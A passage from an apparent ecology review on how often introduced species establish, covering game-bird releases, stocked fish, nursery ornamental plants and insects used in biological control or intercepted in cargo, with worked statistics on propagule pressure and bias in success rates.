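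Between 1951 and 1956, Oregon released about 50,000 chukars, only in areas that its game commission considered suitable, and by 1967 the state had an estimated 1,235,000. Choosing the place helped here, probably because Oregon was copying a success in a similar landscape in a neighbouring state instead of relying on a resemblance to a landscape on another continent.

The state totals need caution because, as with Canterbury's yellowhammers, they may include many birds released after the species had established. Smith and colleagues put Washington's total at 50,900 chukars. If that figure and the earlier figure of 5,800 are both right, almost nine-tenths of the birds were released after 1951, by which time the species had already established there. Moulton, Cropper and Broz (2015), in *Inconsistencies among secondary sources of Chukar Partridge introductions*, also found many disagreements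 between later compilations and an original record of the releases.

In their 2021 study, Smith and colleagues used computer models to test the importance of place. They trained the models on chukar sightings and data on climate and terrain, then mapped where in the United States the bird ought to live. The maps were 88% accurate on average, but a map that marked the whole country as unsuitable would score about 89%, because the paper's figures imply that chukars occupy only about 11% of the mapped area. The better evidence is that the maps show the most suitable habitat in the western states where chukars did establish. The models were much better at recognising unsuitable country than at finding suitable country, which would still have helped an agency decide where not to spend money.

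### The Coturnix quail

While Bump's team was studying birds abroad, state agencies turned to the Coturnix, or Japanese quail, which they had barely studied but which breeds quickly in pens. In 1955 the Missouri Conservation Commission obtained 70 pairs from a California importer, hoping the species could replace the native bobwhite quail where farming had ruined the bobwhite's habitat. A year later the commission had 3,600 birds and was supplying other states.

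Jack Stanford, who worked at the Missouri commission, described what followed in *Coturnix or Japanese Quail Investigations in the United States* (1957). At least 16 states joined in, releasing at least 23,000 quail in 1956 and more than 207,000 in 1957. This two-year total was about two-thirds of the number the federal programme released altogether. Some agencies ran careful trials with numbered leg bands, but others gave eggs and birds to hunters, who released them without keeping records. Publicity had persuaded the hunters that the species would establish if enough birds were released. Stanford blamed his own profession for much of the exaggeration and warned that a failure would "go down in sporting annals as a colossal one".

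The quail was migratory and left the release areas. When Stanford wrote, hunters and others had reported only 197 of the 23,000 birds released in 1956. Of these, 49 had moved away, mostly southward, and one had flown from northern Missouri to the Texas coast.

Kentucky's trial is the most detailed. Stephens's *Coturnix Quail Investigations in Kentucky* reports that the state released 24,147 quail between 1957 and 1959, usually 100 at each site. Most were between 25 and 48 days old and had come straight from heated brooder houses. Staff searched with dogs, listened for calls and collected carcasses. They found 1,466 dead birds, and the rest scattered, many within 48 hours. Observers recorded 28 broods with 117 chicks, but only two sightings of quail on the study areas in the spring after a release.

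Extra care made little difference. In 1957 Kentucky's staff placed most release sites on a grid, regardless of vegetation. The next year they chose fields of grain, grass or clover-like plants, but the quail still did not stay. At one site the staff put out three feeders, which the quail ignored. A pen of captive quail worked better, drawing up to six released birds a day to the food beside it, but only for four days.

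*Failure to Establish Feral Coturnix Quail Populations in Arkansas* (James, 1972) describes what happened to 1,633 quail on three study areas. Most groups vanished within a week or two. Birds from a November release stayed longest, up to 100 days in a district with many overgrown fields. The investigators found signs of predation on only 48 birds, about 3%, so they concluded that most of the others had dispersed. By the time of the paper, the introductions had clearly failed everywhere.

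Dispersal undermines the usual argument for large releases. An Allee effect depends on how many animals remain close enough to each other to breed, and for a migratory bird that number can drop almost to zero within weeks, however many were released.

### What the game-bird records show about numbers

*Patterns of success* draws on records of 1,644 introductions of the 17 species. Ten of the 13 species that always failed in the United States have established elsewhere, so they were not simply poor colonisers. Even the successful species failed repeatedly in some states despite large releases. Among states where at least one species established, releasing more birds was associated with a higher chance of success only for the chukar and the snowcock. Moulton and colleagues conclude that the number of birds released mattered less than the release site.

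That conclusion fits the programme well, but extending it to introductions in general would be a mistake. States released most of these species many times and in large groups. The records therefore contain few very small releases and are little help in judging how much numbers matter for a founding group of five.

Moulton and colleagues also found that some releases continued long after a species had established, so the Franklin Delano Roosevelt effect may explain part of the link for the chukar and the snowcock. Moulton and Cropper suspect the same effect in a 2019 global analysis of birds, in which a fifth of the 1,530 records were for the order that includes pheasants, partridges and quail.

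### Moving native animals

Game agencies did much better with native animals. Translocation means catching or breeding animals and releasing them somewhere else, often to restore a population that has disappeared. Griffith, Scott and colleagues (1989), in *Translocation as a species conservation tool*, surveyed translocations of native birds and mammals in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States between 1973 and 1986. Agencies carried out nearly 700 a year, 90% of them involving game species. Translocations of native game succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 46% for threatened, endangered or sensitive species.

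Rescuers of a threatened bird probably tried at least as hard as managers stocking game, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Threatened species are hard to obtain in large numbers, and whatever made them rare may still be present at the release site. Griffith and colleagues correctly classified 81% of translocations as successes or failures from habitat quality, the site's position within the species' range, the number of animals released, the length of the programme and the species' breeding traits. A later reanalysis of the data did not support the last two as predictors.

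These figures also depend heavily on the mix of species. If the two success rates applied to all the translocations, nine in ten of which involved game, the overall rate would be about 82%. If the translocations had been split evenly between game and threatened species, it would be 66%. In *Avian and mammalian translocations*, Wolf, Griffith and colleagues (1996) looked at birds separately and found that 63% of 134 translocations in the 1987 survey and 67% of 105 in a 1993 survey had produced self-sustaining populations. The original survey did not define "self-sustaining" precisely, so some of these populations may have depended on further releases.

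The success of native game is informative because the foreign birds were also game species, released by agencies with similar aims. Each translocation is a single project, so it is most comparable to a single release site in the federal programme. Junglefowl failed at all 52 of their sites. Native animals were released where their species lived or had recently lived. Bump's biologists tried to find equivalent places for foreign birds by comparing climates, but the results suggest that a similar climate is a poor substitute for evidence that a species can live in a place.

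### Fish, and populations that depend on restocking

Introduced freshwater fish appear to do much better than game birds. Worldwide records for 280 species list 1,189 successful introductions and 489 failures, a success rate of 71%. All 46 species introduced to nine or more countries had established in at least one. That result does not require a high success rate, because a species with a 30% chance in each country would have a 96% chance of establishing in at least one of nine. People may also have stopped exporting fish that kept failing, which would leave mostly successful species among the 46.

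Ruesink (2005), in *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions*, counted only the first introduction of a species from one country to another, so that a fish shipped along the same route twenty times would not count as twenty successes. The data came from FishBase, an online encyclopedia, and contained 1,424 such cases. This method cannot show whether the first shipment or a later one founded the population, so the share established is not the chance of success for a single release.

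The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recorded 49 introductions that established self-sustaining populations of trout and other cold-water fish in tropical countries. The fish found suitable conditions in cold water at high altitude, and FAO regards them as permanent additions to the fauna. Someone comparing only average national climates would have expected many of these introductions to fail.

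In other waters the fish persist only because people keep adding more. These are maintained populations, and a simple model explains why they are easy to mistake for established ones. Suppose an agency adds *R* fish to a lake every year. Let λ be the number of fish alive next year for each fish alive now, counting both survivors and their young. Then

fish next year = λ × fish this year + *R*

Without stocking, a fish population changes by a factor of λ each year, so it can sustain itself only if λ is at least 1. If λ is below 1 and *R* new fish are added each year, the population still settles at a steady size of *R* divided by (1 − λ). With 1,000 new fish a year and λ = 0.5, the lake holds 2,000 fish just after each stocking. With λ = 0.8 it holds 5,000, and some of them may have hatched there. Finding plenty of fish, or even young ones, therefore doesn't prove that the species has established.

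The way to test whether a stocked population has established is to stop stocking and wait, possibly for a long time. If the population halves each year (λ = 0.5), the 2,000 fish would be down to about two after ten years. If it shrinks by a fifth each year (λ = 0.8), the 5,000 would still number more than 500 after ten years and nearly 60 after twenty. A survey five years after the last stocking could easily record a dying population as an established one.

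Counting fish populations that depend on yearly stocking as established can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose an agency stocks 100 lakes, and the fish would persist unaided in 30, persist only because of yearly stocking in 50, and have died out in 20. The success rate is 80% if every surviving population counts, but 30% if only self-sustaining ones do.

| How a researcher treats the 50 restocked lakes | Successes | Lakes counted | Success rate |
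|---|---|---|---|
| As successes, because fish are present | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| As failures, because the fish need restocking | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Left out, because the outcome is unknown | 30 | 50 | 60% |

The correct figure is 30% under the definition of an established population. But researchers can calculate it only if they know which lakes would keep their fish without further stocking, which an agency never learns if it stocks every year.

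Real records contain the same ambiguity. The most common outcome in the FAO data, with 440 cases (32.5%), is a species that persists either at very low density over a wide area or as isolated populations in single water bodies or fish farms. A sparse wild population may well have established, but fish in a farm have only been imported, and those in a single lake might depend on restocking. Counting the whole category as successes instead of failures raises the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Even if only half of the cases depend on people, counting them as successes still adds about 16 points, which is more than the 10% that the tens rule predicts.

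Releases and escapes also make it hard to tell where game birds have established. Smith and colleagues found many records of chukars outside the species' established range, which biologists usually attribute to releases from private game ranches and to escapes. Counting those birds as established would make introductions look successful in several states where they failed.

Some releases were never meant to found a population. Between 1956 and 1958, Indiana's conservation department released 9,164 Coturnix quail on three state hunting areas for controlled shooting. If hunters shot all the birds, the releases succeeded, but a database of introductions could mistakenly list them as failures.

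## Garden plants sold by nurseries

Like the quail Indiana released for hunting, garden plants were not meant to start wild populations, but they have established far more often than the tens rule predicts. Most of the evidence comes from old nursery catalogues, which also list the many plants that never spread beyond the garden.

### From the nursery to the wild

A nursery imports seeds or living plants, propagates them and sells them, often far from where it grew them. *Naturalization of ornamental plants in the United States depends on cultivation* (Kinlock, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that American nurseries sold by mail and through travelling agents. Each buyer's garden becomes a separate place from which a plant can spread, and a shrub there may drop seed for decades. Wind, birds or dumped garden waste carry some seeds and roots out of the garden. Most seedlings die. Some species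 persist outside gardens only as casuals, which depend on repeated escapes, and others eventually establish.

Establishment is hard to confirm near houses because seedlings beside a garden may depend on the parent plants inside it. Trout in a stocked lake may similarly depend on a hatchery.

Some plants in a catalogue cannot take this route. Lavoie, Joly and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining naturalization and invasiveness*, found 1,375 kinds of plant in ten catalogues printed in Québec between 1817 and 1894. They excluded tropical indoor plants and plants that nurseries sold only as food. Of the remaining 684 outdoor ornamentals, 188 (27%) have naturalized. Those 188 are only 14% of all the plants in the catalogues.

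### How many of the plants on sale established

Kinlock and colleagues give an overall figure for the United States. They collected 319 nursery catalogues, seed catalogues and newspaper advertisements from 1719 to 1946, picked out 3,949 non-native ornamentals and checked which now have self-sustaining populations in the 48 contiguous states. The answer was 1,603, or 40.6%. Shares elsewhere are lower:

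| Place | Dates of sale or planting | Species | Established | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Kinlock and colleagues) | 1719–1946 | 3,949 | 1,603 | 41% |
| Québec (Lavoie and colleagues) | 1817–1894 | 684 | 188 | 27% |
| New Zealand | 1860s–1990s | 1,395 | 340 | 24% |
| Germany | from 1492 | 435 | 79 | 18% |
| Florida | 1886–1930 | 1,908 | about 290 | 15% |
| Hawaii (Schmidt and Drake) | 1840–1999 | 7,866 | 420 | 5% |

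The benchmark for these figures should be 1%, not one in ten, because a plant on sale must still escape into the wild and then establish, and the tens rule gives each step a one-in-ten chance. At the top of Williamson's range, the prediction rises to 4%. All six shares are higher than 4%.

Naturalization rates differ between places partly because the places differ in size. Kinlock and colleagues estimate that a typical species had at most a 4% chance of naturalizing in any one state, but a species with an independent 1% chance in each of 48 states would have a 38% chance of establishing in at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a plant can spread across state borders. The American count also includes plants native to one part of the country that people took to another, and these may have established more easily than plants from overseas.

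The share of species that naturalize also depends on how researchers choose their plants. The German list comes from a book on the history of garden flowers that covers few recent or rarely planted species, so its 18% is probably too high. The New Zealand share may be too high for a different reason. Dawes, Bufford and Hulme (2025), in *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization*, searched that country's catalogues only for genera (groups of closely related species) that include a known environmental weed. Of the 956 species in their final dataset, 338 (35%) had naturalized. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025), also based on New Zealand catalogues, reports that 340 of 1,395 species had naturalized, the figure in the table.

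The two studies have almost the same number of successes, so they probably used the same database. Dawes and colleagues kept only plants with nearly complete records of traits such as height and hardiness. If the database was the same, this requirement removed about 440 species, almost all of them failures, and raised the success rate from 24% to 35%.

Nursery catalogues contain no accidental arrivals, so these shares cannot show whether an escaped ornamental does better than a weed that arrived in crop seed. Czech records cover several routes into one country, so they are better suited to that comparison.

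### Places of sale as a measure of propagule pressure

Nobody knows how many individuals of each species gardeners planted, so as a rough measure researchers count the places that sold a species, the catalogues that listed it or the years it stayed on the market. Lavoie and colleagues point out that a catalogue records what a nursery offered, not what customers bought.

In *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion*, Fertakos and Bradley (2024) recorded how many locations had offered each plant species for sale and how long it had been available. *Under pressure*, a summary of their study, reports that the dataset covered 11,408 species that American nurseries sold between 1719 and 1978. Fertakos and Bradley counted a species as established if it had at least one self-sustaining population, and as invasive if it was spreading and doing harm.

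The number of places where nurseries had offered a species and its time on the market together strongly predicted whether it had established. The number of places was the better predictor, and a species offered in as few as eight was likely to have established.

Eight locations may still mean a great many plants. One nursery could supply hundreds of gardens in several states every year, so eight locations are not comparable to eight released birds. If "likely" means an even chance, and every location gives the species the same independent chance of establishing, that chance is about 8% per location, since 1 − 0.92^8 is roughly one half. A species sold in one place would then have an 8% chance of establishing, and one sold in twenty places about an 80% chance. These figures are only illustrations, because popular plants probably differ from unpopular ones in other ways.

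UMass Amherst's *Invasive Plants Are Still for Sale as Garden Ornamentals, Research Shows* describes a survey in which 1,330 nurseries, garden centres and online sellers offered hundreds of invasive species, including 20 that are illegal to grow or sell anywhere in the United States.

#### Why sales predict invasion poorly

Sales history poorly predicted which established plants became invasive, and the relationship was only marginally significant. Dawes and colleagues found the same contrast in New Zealand. Naturalized plants had appeared in more catalogues than non-naturalized plants, but neither catalogue frequency nor any trait reliably predicted which naturalized plants the government listed as environmental weeds. In *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*, Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024) also linked human land use, which probably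 reflects the number of introductions, more closely to establishment than to invasion.

A plausible explanation is that planting helps a species survive while it is rare, whereas its later spread depends on its own traits and the habitats it reaches. But the contrast may be partly statistical. If most established species were widely sold, their sales histories would differ less, and any effect of sales on invasion would be harder to detect. The label "invasive" also depends on someone noticing and recording harm.

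More planting can increase the number of invasive species even if it doesn't affect whether an established species becomes invasive. Suppose one established species in ten becomes invasive, however widely it was sold. If 200 of 1,000 species on sale establish, 20 become invasive. If wider sales raise the number that establish to 400, 40 become invasive.

### Plants that gardeners favoured

Nurseries might sell a plant widely because it grows well in the local climate, which would also help it in the wild. The link between sales and establishment would then exaggerate the effect of planting. Conversely, a trait might seem to help plants establish only because gardeners like plants that have it. Ecologists call the tendency to introduce some kinds of species earlier or more often than others *introduction bias*.

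Maurel, Hanspach and colleagues (2016), in *Introduction bias affects relationships between the characteristics of ornamental alien plants*, tried to separate the effects of traits from those of planting among the 435 German species. They recorded when each species came into cultivation, how many German botanical gardens grew it, where it was native and several of its traits. They then used path analysis, a statistical method that splits an association into direct and indirect routes. For example, cold tolerance might help a plant establish directly, by letting it survive frost, and indirectly, because botanical gardens grow hardy plants more often and widely grown plants have more chances to escape.

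Hardiness had a direct effect of 0.174 and an indirect effect of 0.082 through introduction history. The indirect effect was almost a third of the total, so a researcher who ignored introduction history would overstate the direct benefit of hardiness by nearly half.

Some other characteristics affected naturalization only indirectly, through introduction history. Woody plants naturalized more often than herbs because more gardens grew them. Plants from elsewhere in Europe did well because people had introduced them earlier, and botanical gardens grew long-cultivated plants more widely. By contrast, only 3% of the benefit of a large native range came through introduction history.

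*The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) found that annual plants were less likely to establish. Maurel and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because gardeners prefer longer-lived plants.

The number of botanical gardens also had an effect after the model allowed for the measured traits, which supports the idea that planting itself helps species to establish. However, the garden records run from 1989 to 2005, long after many of the species had arrived, so Maurel and colleagues had to assume that recent planting resembles past planting. Some gardens may also have acquired a plant because it was already common in the wild. The model explained 27% of the variation in naturalization, so unmeasured qualities may have made a plant both popular and good at surviving.

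An even earlier bias affects which species people import. *Characteristics of the naturalized flora of Southern Africa* examined 5,317 species that people had introduced there for cultivation. Australasian species made up a larger share of those that had naturalized than of the world's plants, entirely because people had been more likely to import Australasian plants.

### Years on the market

Pemberton and Liu (2007), in *Marketing time determines naturalization of horticultural plants in Florida*, checked the 1,908 non-native species in the catalogues that Florida's Royal Palm Nursery issued between 1886 and 1930 against a 2006 atlas of the state's plants. They found that 15% had naturalized. Among plants the nursery had sold for 30 years or longer, the share was 70%, according to USDA ARS, the US government's agricultural research service.

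Thirty years of sales put far more plants into gardens than one year does. Nurseries also have good reason to keep selling plants that thrive and drop those that die. In Québec, Lavoie and colleagues found that plants unable to stand the cold tended to disappear from the market or from nature. The 70% therefore probably reflects both more planting and a better match to Florida's climate. The sales are less likely to have followed success in the wild, as some bird releases did, because the catalogues end 76 years before the atlas.

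Time and planting are hard to separate in most of these records. In the New Zealand catalogues, plants listed over a longer span of years also tended to appear in more catalogues (correlation 0.93). Fertakos and Bradley found that time was the weaker predictor. In Germany, time had no direct effect, and older introductions did better only because more botanical gardens grew them. Time on the market may therefore matter mainly because it allows more planting.

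Kinlock and colleagues found that years in cultivation and the number of catalogues listing a plant both raised its chance of naturalizing, and that the second had a particularly strong effect. Together, the two accounted for about 13% of the variation in which species naturalized in which states. Allowing for other differences between species raised this to 48%. Shade-tolerant and long-lived plants did relatively well in forested states, while short-lived plants and those that need sun benefited where farmers had turned land into pasture.

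### Plants that have not established yet

Many garden plants take decades to establish, so a count made today misses some that will establish later. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* measured the delay in New Zealand between a plant's first appearance in a catalogue and when it naturalized. The delay averaged 60 years for the 340 naturalized species.

The true average is probably longer, because this one leaves out species that will naturalize later. The records stop in 2020, so a plant first sold in 1980 counts only if it naturalized within 40 years.

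To illustrate how much the delay could matter, suppose 30% of the species on sale will eventually establish, each with a constant yearly chance of doing so and an average wait of 60 years. After *t* years, a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/60) of that 30% will have established.

| Years since first sale | Eventual successes already established | Success rate on record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 12% |
| 60 | 63% | 19% |
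| 120 | 86% | 26% |

The same plants could thus seem to have a success rate of 12% or 26%, depending on when someone counts them. This may help explain the low share in Hawaii, where some of the 7,866 species had been grown for only a short time. Ecologists use the term *invasion debt* for the establishments and invasions still to come from past introductions. New Zealand began restricting imports of ornamental plants only in the last 30 years, so its gardens probably contain many species that will naturalize in the coming decades.

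Delays may be getting shorter. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* (2021) predicts that increasing horticultural activity will reduce them. British records support this prediction, but delays in New Zealand have not changed significantly. If delays are shortening in some countries, fewer recently imported plants there have yet to naturalise than the model implies.

Naturalized plants can go through a separate delay before they spread. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) studied its length using herbarium records of 3,505 naturalized species in nine regions. This delay is in addition to the 60 years between first sale and naturalization.

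Today's naturalization rates are therefore minimums for any fixed list of plants, but most plants on an old list that have not yet naturalized probably never will. Maurel and colleagues suggest that most cultivated species fail to naturalize however long people grow them. Lavoie and colleagues think that plants first sold more than a century ago and still absent from the wild are unlikely to naturalize, at least in the present climate.

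## Insects released for pest control and insects that arrive in cargo

Unlike nursery catalogues, the records for insects cover both deliberate and accidental introductions. Entomologists have documented thousands of deliberate introductions of insects to control pests, and border inspectors have recorded the insects they find in cargo.

### Where the 10% and 33% figures come from

The National Academies give establishment rates of about 10% for non-native insects in general and about 33% for biological control agents. The two figures probably count different things, so the threefold gap between them may not measure a benefit of deliberate introduction.

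The 10% is a share of species, and it probably wasn't measured, since most accidental arrivals go unrecorded. It comes from Williamson and Fitter's 1996 paper, which also set out the steps of the tens rule, so it may be that rule applied to insects. Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, credit Williamson with a 10% rate for invasive weeds too, which suggests the figure is a general rule of thumb.

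The 33% figure is better supported, but it is most likely a rate per introduction rather than per species. Vercken and colleagues cite reviews of biological control that give rates of up to 30%, and the largest database of introductions gives 32.6%. The familiar threefold gap therefore seems to come from comparing an assumed rate per species with a measured rate per introduction.

### How an agent reaches the field

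Many non-native pests have left their natural enemies behind, so specialists search the pests' native ranges for them. They sometimes collect the same insect in several countries, hoping that one population will be better suited to the new climate.

Next, specialists test what else the insect attacks. US regulators made approval much stricter after reports that weevils introduced to control weedy thistles were also eating native thistles. The tests are meant to protect other species, but they also require specialists to learn what the insect eats and how to keep it alive.

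Specialists then usually breed the insect in captivity. According to UC Riverside, some programmes skip this step and release repeated shipments from abroad, because the insect is hard to rear or they lack the money or facilities. A programme can claim success once the insect has permanently established in at least one place. That population can then spread on its own or supply insects for further releases.

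The New Zealand institute Landcare Research imported the leaf beetle *Neolema ogloblini* from two places in Brazil to attack *Tradescantia fluminensis*, a garden plant that now covers forest floors. The institute reared the beetles and released about 200 adults at a time. By contrast, an insect that arrives in a shipping crate may be alone, and the plant it eats may not grow near the port.

### Insects released against other insects

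The entomologist David Greathead compiled the BIOCAT database to record every deliberate introduction of an insect to control another insect. By the end of 2010 it contained 6,158 introductions of 2,384 agent species, against 588 pests in 148 countries. Of these introductions, 2,007 (32.6%) led to establishment. Seehausen et al. (2021) put the share of introduced agents that controlled their target pest at about 10%.

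In BIOCAT, an "introduction" is one agent species brought to one country or territory, dated by the first year. Some counts treat populations from different source countries as separate introductions. One introduction may include releases at many sites over several years, so the 32.6% is roughly the chance that an agent establishes somewhere in a country where specialists try it.

The true rate could be higher or lower. BIOCAT lists an introduction as a failure if nobody reported the outcome. For parasitic insects released against leaf-mining flies, about 30% of outcomes are unknown. If the same were true of the whole database, the success rate among introductions with known outcomes would be 47%. But researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, so some failed introductions may be missing from the database.

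The share that established declined slowly from the 1910s to the 1940s, then rose steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s, when it passed 50%. In the 1950s and 1960s, many practitioners released almost any natural enemy that seemed to have a chance, with little study of its needs. From the 1970s, they studied natural enemies more closely and introduced fewer of them.

This pattern suggests that careful selection helps, and the evidence is stronger than for American game birds, where years of fieldwork brought no clear improvement. But later programmes could also draw on decades of experience with rearing and releasing insects, and may more often have reused agents that had already worked elsewhere, so it is unclear from the rise alone how much of the improvement came from choosing better species.

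### Insects released against weeds

Weed control agents establish much more often. The standard record of their releases is a world catalogue, now an online database. According to iBiocontrol's *Biological Control of Weeds*, each entry gives the year of an agent's first release against a particular weed in a country. Later releases in the same country can get their own entries, for example if the insects came from a different source.

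The catalogue contained 1,555 such releases of 468 agent species in 90 countries up to 2012. Most agents were beetles, moths or flies, and some were mites or fungi. The agents established in 982 of the releases (63.2%), almost twice BIOCAT's rate, and 332 of the 468 species (70.9%) established at least once.

The rate per species is close to the rate per release, even though each species was released more than three times on average. A species with three independent 63% chances would establish somewhere 95% of the time. The real figure is much lower, probably because releases were unevenly distributed among species. Specialists tend to pass a successful species on to other countries and abandon one that fails, so many of the species that failed may have been tried only once.

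There are several likely reasons why weed agents establish more often than agents used against insects:

- **Food is easy to find.** A weed stays in one place and often grows in dense stands, so specialists can put beetles directly on their food and near potential mates. Parasitic wasps must find insects that move, hide or are present for only part of the year.
- **Specialists may study each agent more closely.** Before releasing a weed agent, they have to show that it will not eat crops or native plants. They have also tried only about a fifth as many species as their colleagues who work on insect pests.
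- **The records differ.** Weed scientists supplied much of the catalogue's data themselves, whereas BIOCAT relies on published reports and counts unknown outcomes as failures.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. The type of insect matters even among weed agents, since 67% of beetle releases established compared with 52% of moth releases. Success elsewhere does not guarantee that an agent will establish. Many of the agents sent to the Caribbean had already succeeded in other countries, yet only 35% of Caribbean releases established.

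### Field experiments on release size

Biological control programmes also let ecologists run experiments that would be unethical with most non-native species. Because the insects will be released anyway, researchers can vary how many they release at each site and see which populations survive. This avoids the main problem with the bird records, which is that people may have released more birds of a species because it was already succeeding.

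Grevstad (1999), in *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*, studied two species of *Galerucella* leaf beetle that programmes were introducing to control purple loosestrife. She released groups of 20, 60, 180 or 540 beetles into stands of the weed at 36 sites in central New York State and counted them over the next three years. In both species, larger groups were more likely to establish and grew faster relative to their size, as expected with an Allee effect.

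In a second test, Grevstad released 20 pregnant females separately. One founded a population that lasted until the end of the study, three generations later. This suggests that a single female has about a 5% chance of founding a population, though one success is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence. At that rate, if each female's fate is independent, ten females have a 40% chance and thirty have a 79% chance.

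In New Zealand, Memmott and colleagues (2005) released even smaller groups of a psyllid, a tiny sap-sucking insect, with 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 or 270 adults at each site. Larger releases were again more likely to establish, but the researchers found no Allee effect. About 30% of the release sites were destroyed during the five-year study, and releasing more insects at a site could not have prevented that.

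*Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects* (Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2021) reports a more tightly controlled experiment with the beetle *Neolema ogloblini*. The researchers set out patches of potted host plants, each patch about one square metre, at 30 sites at least 500 metres apart. They released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 young, unmated beetles at each site, with five sites for each number. They watered the plants and, after 10 and 19 weeks, searched them for pupae (the stage between larva and adult).

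No pupae appeared at 11 of the 30 sites, all of which had received 16 beetles or fewer. The results therefore divide as follows:

| Beetles released at each site | Sites | Sites that produced pupae | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–16 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 32 or 64 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The species, food and care were the same at every site, so the twofold gap came from release size alone. At four of the sites that received two or four beetles, the insects vanished within a week. At other sites, small groups fed and laid eggs for weeks, but their young died before pupating. Williams and colleagues often saw spiders and predatory mites eating eggs and larvae, and they suggest that small groups may not have produced enough young to outlast the predators.

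However, the experiment counted a population as established if any young reached the pupal stage in the first season. No population had to survive a winter, and the plants were watered. Groups of about 40 might be enough by this measure, but the researchers recommend releasing at least 100 for weed control.

The number seems to be similar in real programmes. Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Paynter and colleagues, which found that insects released to control weeds in New Zealand could establish from releases of fewer than 500, but that releases of fewer than 50 were likely to fail. Once a release includes a few hundred insects, adding more probably helps less than finding another suitable site. Below 50, the number of insects may determine whether they establish, and many accidental arrivals are probably that small.

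### Insects that inspectors find in cargo

When inspectors find a live insect in cargo, baggage or packing material, they can identify it and record an *interception*. Researchers use the number of interceptions as a rough measure of how often a species arrives. It is rough because inspectors examine only some of what enters a country, so other insects of the same species may get through.

Suarez, Holway and Ward (2005), in *The role of opportunity in the unintentional introduction of nonnative ants*, studied ants that inspectors intercepted at American ports between 1927 and 1985. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that 28 of the 232 species (12%) are now established in the United States. Species intercepted more often were more likely to have established.

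Ground-nesting ants also established more often than tree-nesting ones. UC San Diego reports that slightly more than half of 156 identified species nested in trees, and that "only 14 percent" of these, four species, had established. But four out of about 80 is 5%. The 14% is probably the share of the 28 established species that nested in trees. If all 28 were among the 156 identified species, about 32% of the species that did not nest in trees established, which is about the same as BIOCAT's rate for insects that specialists had selected and released.

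Ants reaching New Zealand established more often overall. Lester (2005) found quarantine records for 66 species, of which 17 (26%) had established and 43 had failed. The other six count as casual because people occasionally found their nests but none lasted. The three groups differed in how often inspectors had intercepted them and in the temperatures at the coldest edge of their range.

Interception counts alone are a poor guide to which species will establish. *Analysis of Recent Interception Records Reveals Frequent Transport of Arboreal Ants* examined 439 interceptions in Taiwan over eight years. Most of the ants came in timber, and the most common nested in trees or wood. They differed from the kinds of ant that had established in Taiwan. The number of interceptions helped predict establishment only when combined with traits such as nesting habits.

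Taiwan and New Zealand also both receive many ants from places where the species are not native. These ants have already survived one accidental move, much as a weed-control agent may have succeeded in another country before specialists send it on. Cargo can therefore favour good colonisers even though nobody chooses them. This also complicates the link between interceptions and establishment, because a species that establishes in many ports will board more ships, and frequent interceptions may partly result from that earlier success.

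#### Why cutting arrivals may not help much

A larger set of records covers beetles that live in wood, which travel in crates, pallets and sawn timber. In *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates of biological invaders*, Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014) used 13,828 interceptions of 444 species of bark beetle and longhorned beetle in the United States and New Zealand between 1949 and 2008. They found that establishment did not rise in proportion to arrivals, so treatments that keep insects out of cargo would have to be highly effective to reduce future establishments substantially.

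The formula for propagule pressure explains how this can happen. If 100 groups of a beetle species arrive, each with an independent 5% chance of establishing, the species is almost certain to establish.

| Arriving groups | Reduction in arrivals | Chance that the species establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 99% | 5% |

Halving the number of arrivals barely changes this species' chance of establishing, but it would nearly halve the chance for a species that arrives only once or twice. The effect of a border measure therefore depends on how many incoming species arrive rarely and how many arrive often.

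#### Species that inspectors never see

Interception records also miss many species. In *Interception frequency of exotic bark and ambrosia beetles*, Brockerhoff, Bain and colleagues (2006) counted more than 1,500 interceptions of 103 species in New Zealand between 1950 and 2000, but thought many more species had probably arrived. For the later two-country analysis, Leung et al. (2014) give an estimate of 2,468 beetle species that could invade, more than five times the 444 in the interception records.

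*Considering unseen arrivals in predictions of establishment risk*, by Turner, Plank and colleagues, presents a model that estimates how many species have got past border controls. The model includes "unseen arrivals", species that have arrived but that inspectors have never intercepted and that have not established. A success rate calculated from interceptions alone leaves out these failures.

### How large is the gap?

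The fairest comparison available is between species in a single country. The ant studies record whether each intercepted species established in the United States or in New Zealand, while BIOCAT and the weed catalogue mostly record whether an agent established in the country that introduced it.

| Insects | What is counted | Total | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants intercepted in the United States (Suarez and colleagues) | Species in one country | 232 | 28 | 12% |
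| Ants intercepted in New Zealand (Lester) | Species in one country | 66 | 17 | 26% |
| Agents against insects (BIOCAT) | Introductions to a country | 6,158 | 2,007 | 33% |
| Agents against weeds (world catalogue) | Introductions to a country | 1,555 | 982 | 63% |
| Agents against weeds (world catalogue) | Species, anywhere | 468 | 332 | 71% |
| All insects that arrive in cargo | Arriving groups | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

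Insects released for pest control establish more often than insects that arrive in cargo, but the size of the gap depends on the groups compared. Insects released against other insects establish only slightly more often than ants intercepted in New Zealand, while those released against weeds establish five times as often as ants intercepted in the United States. The often-quoted threefold gap lies within this range.

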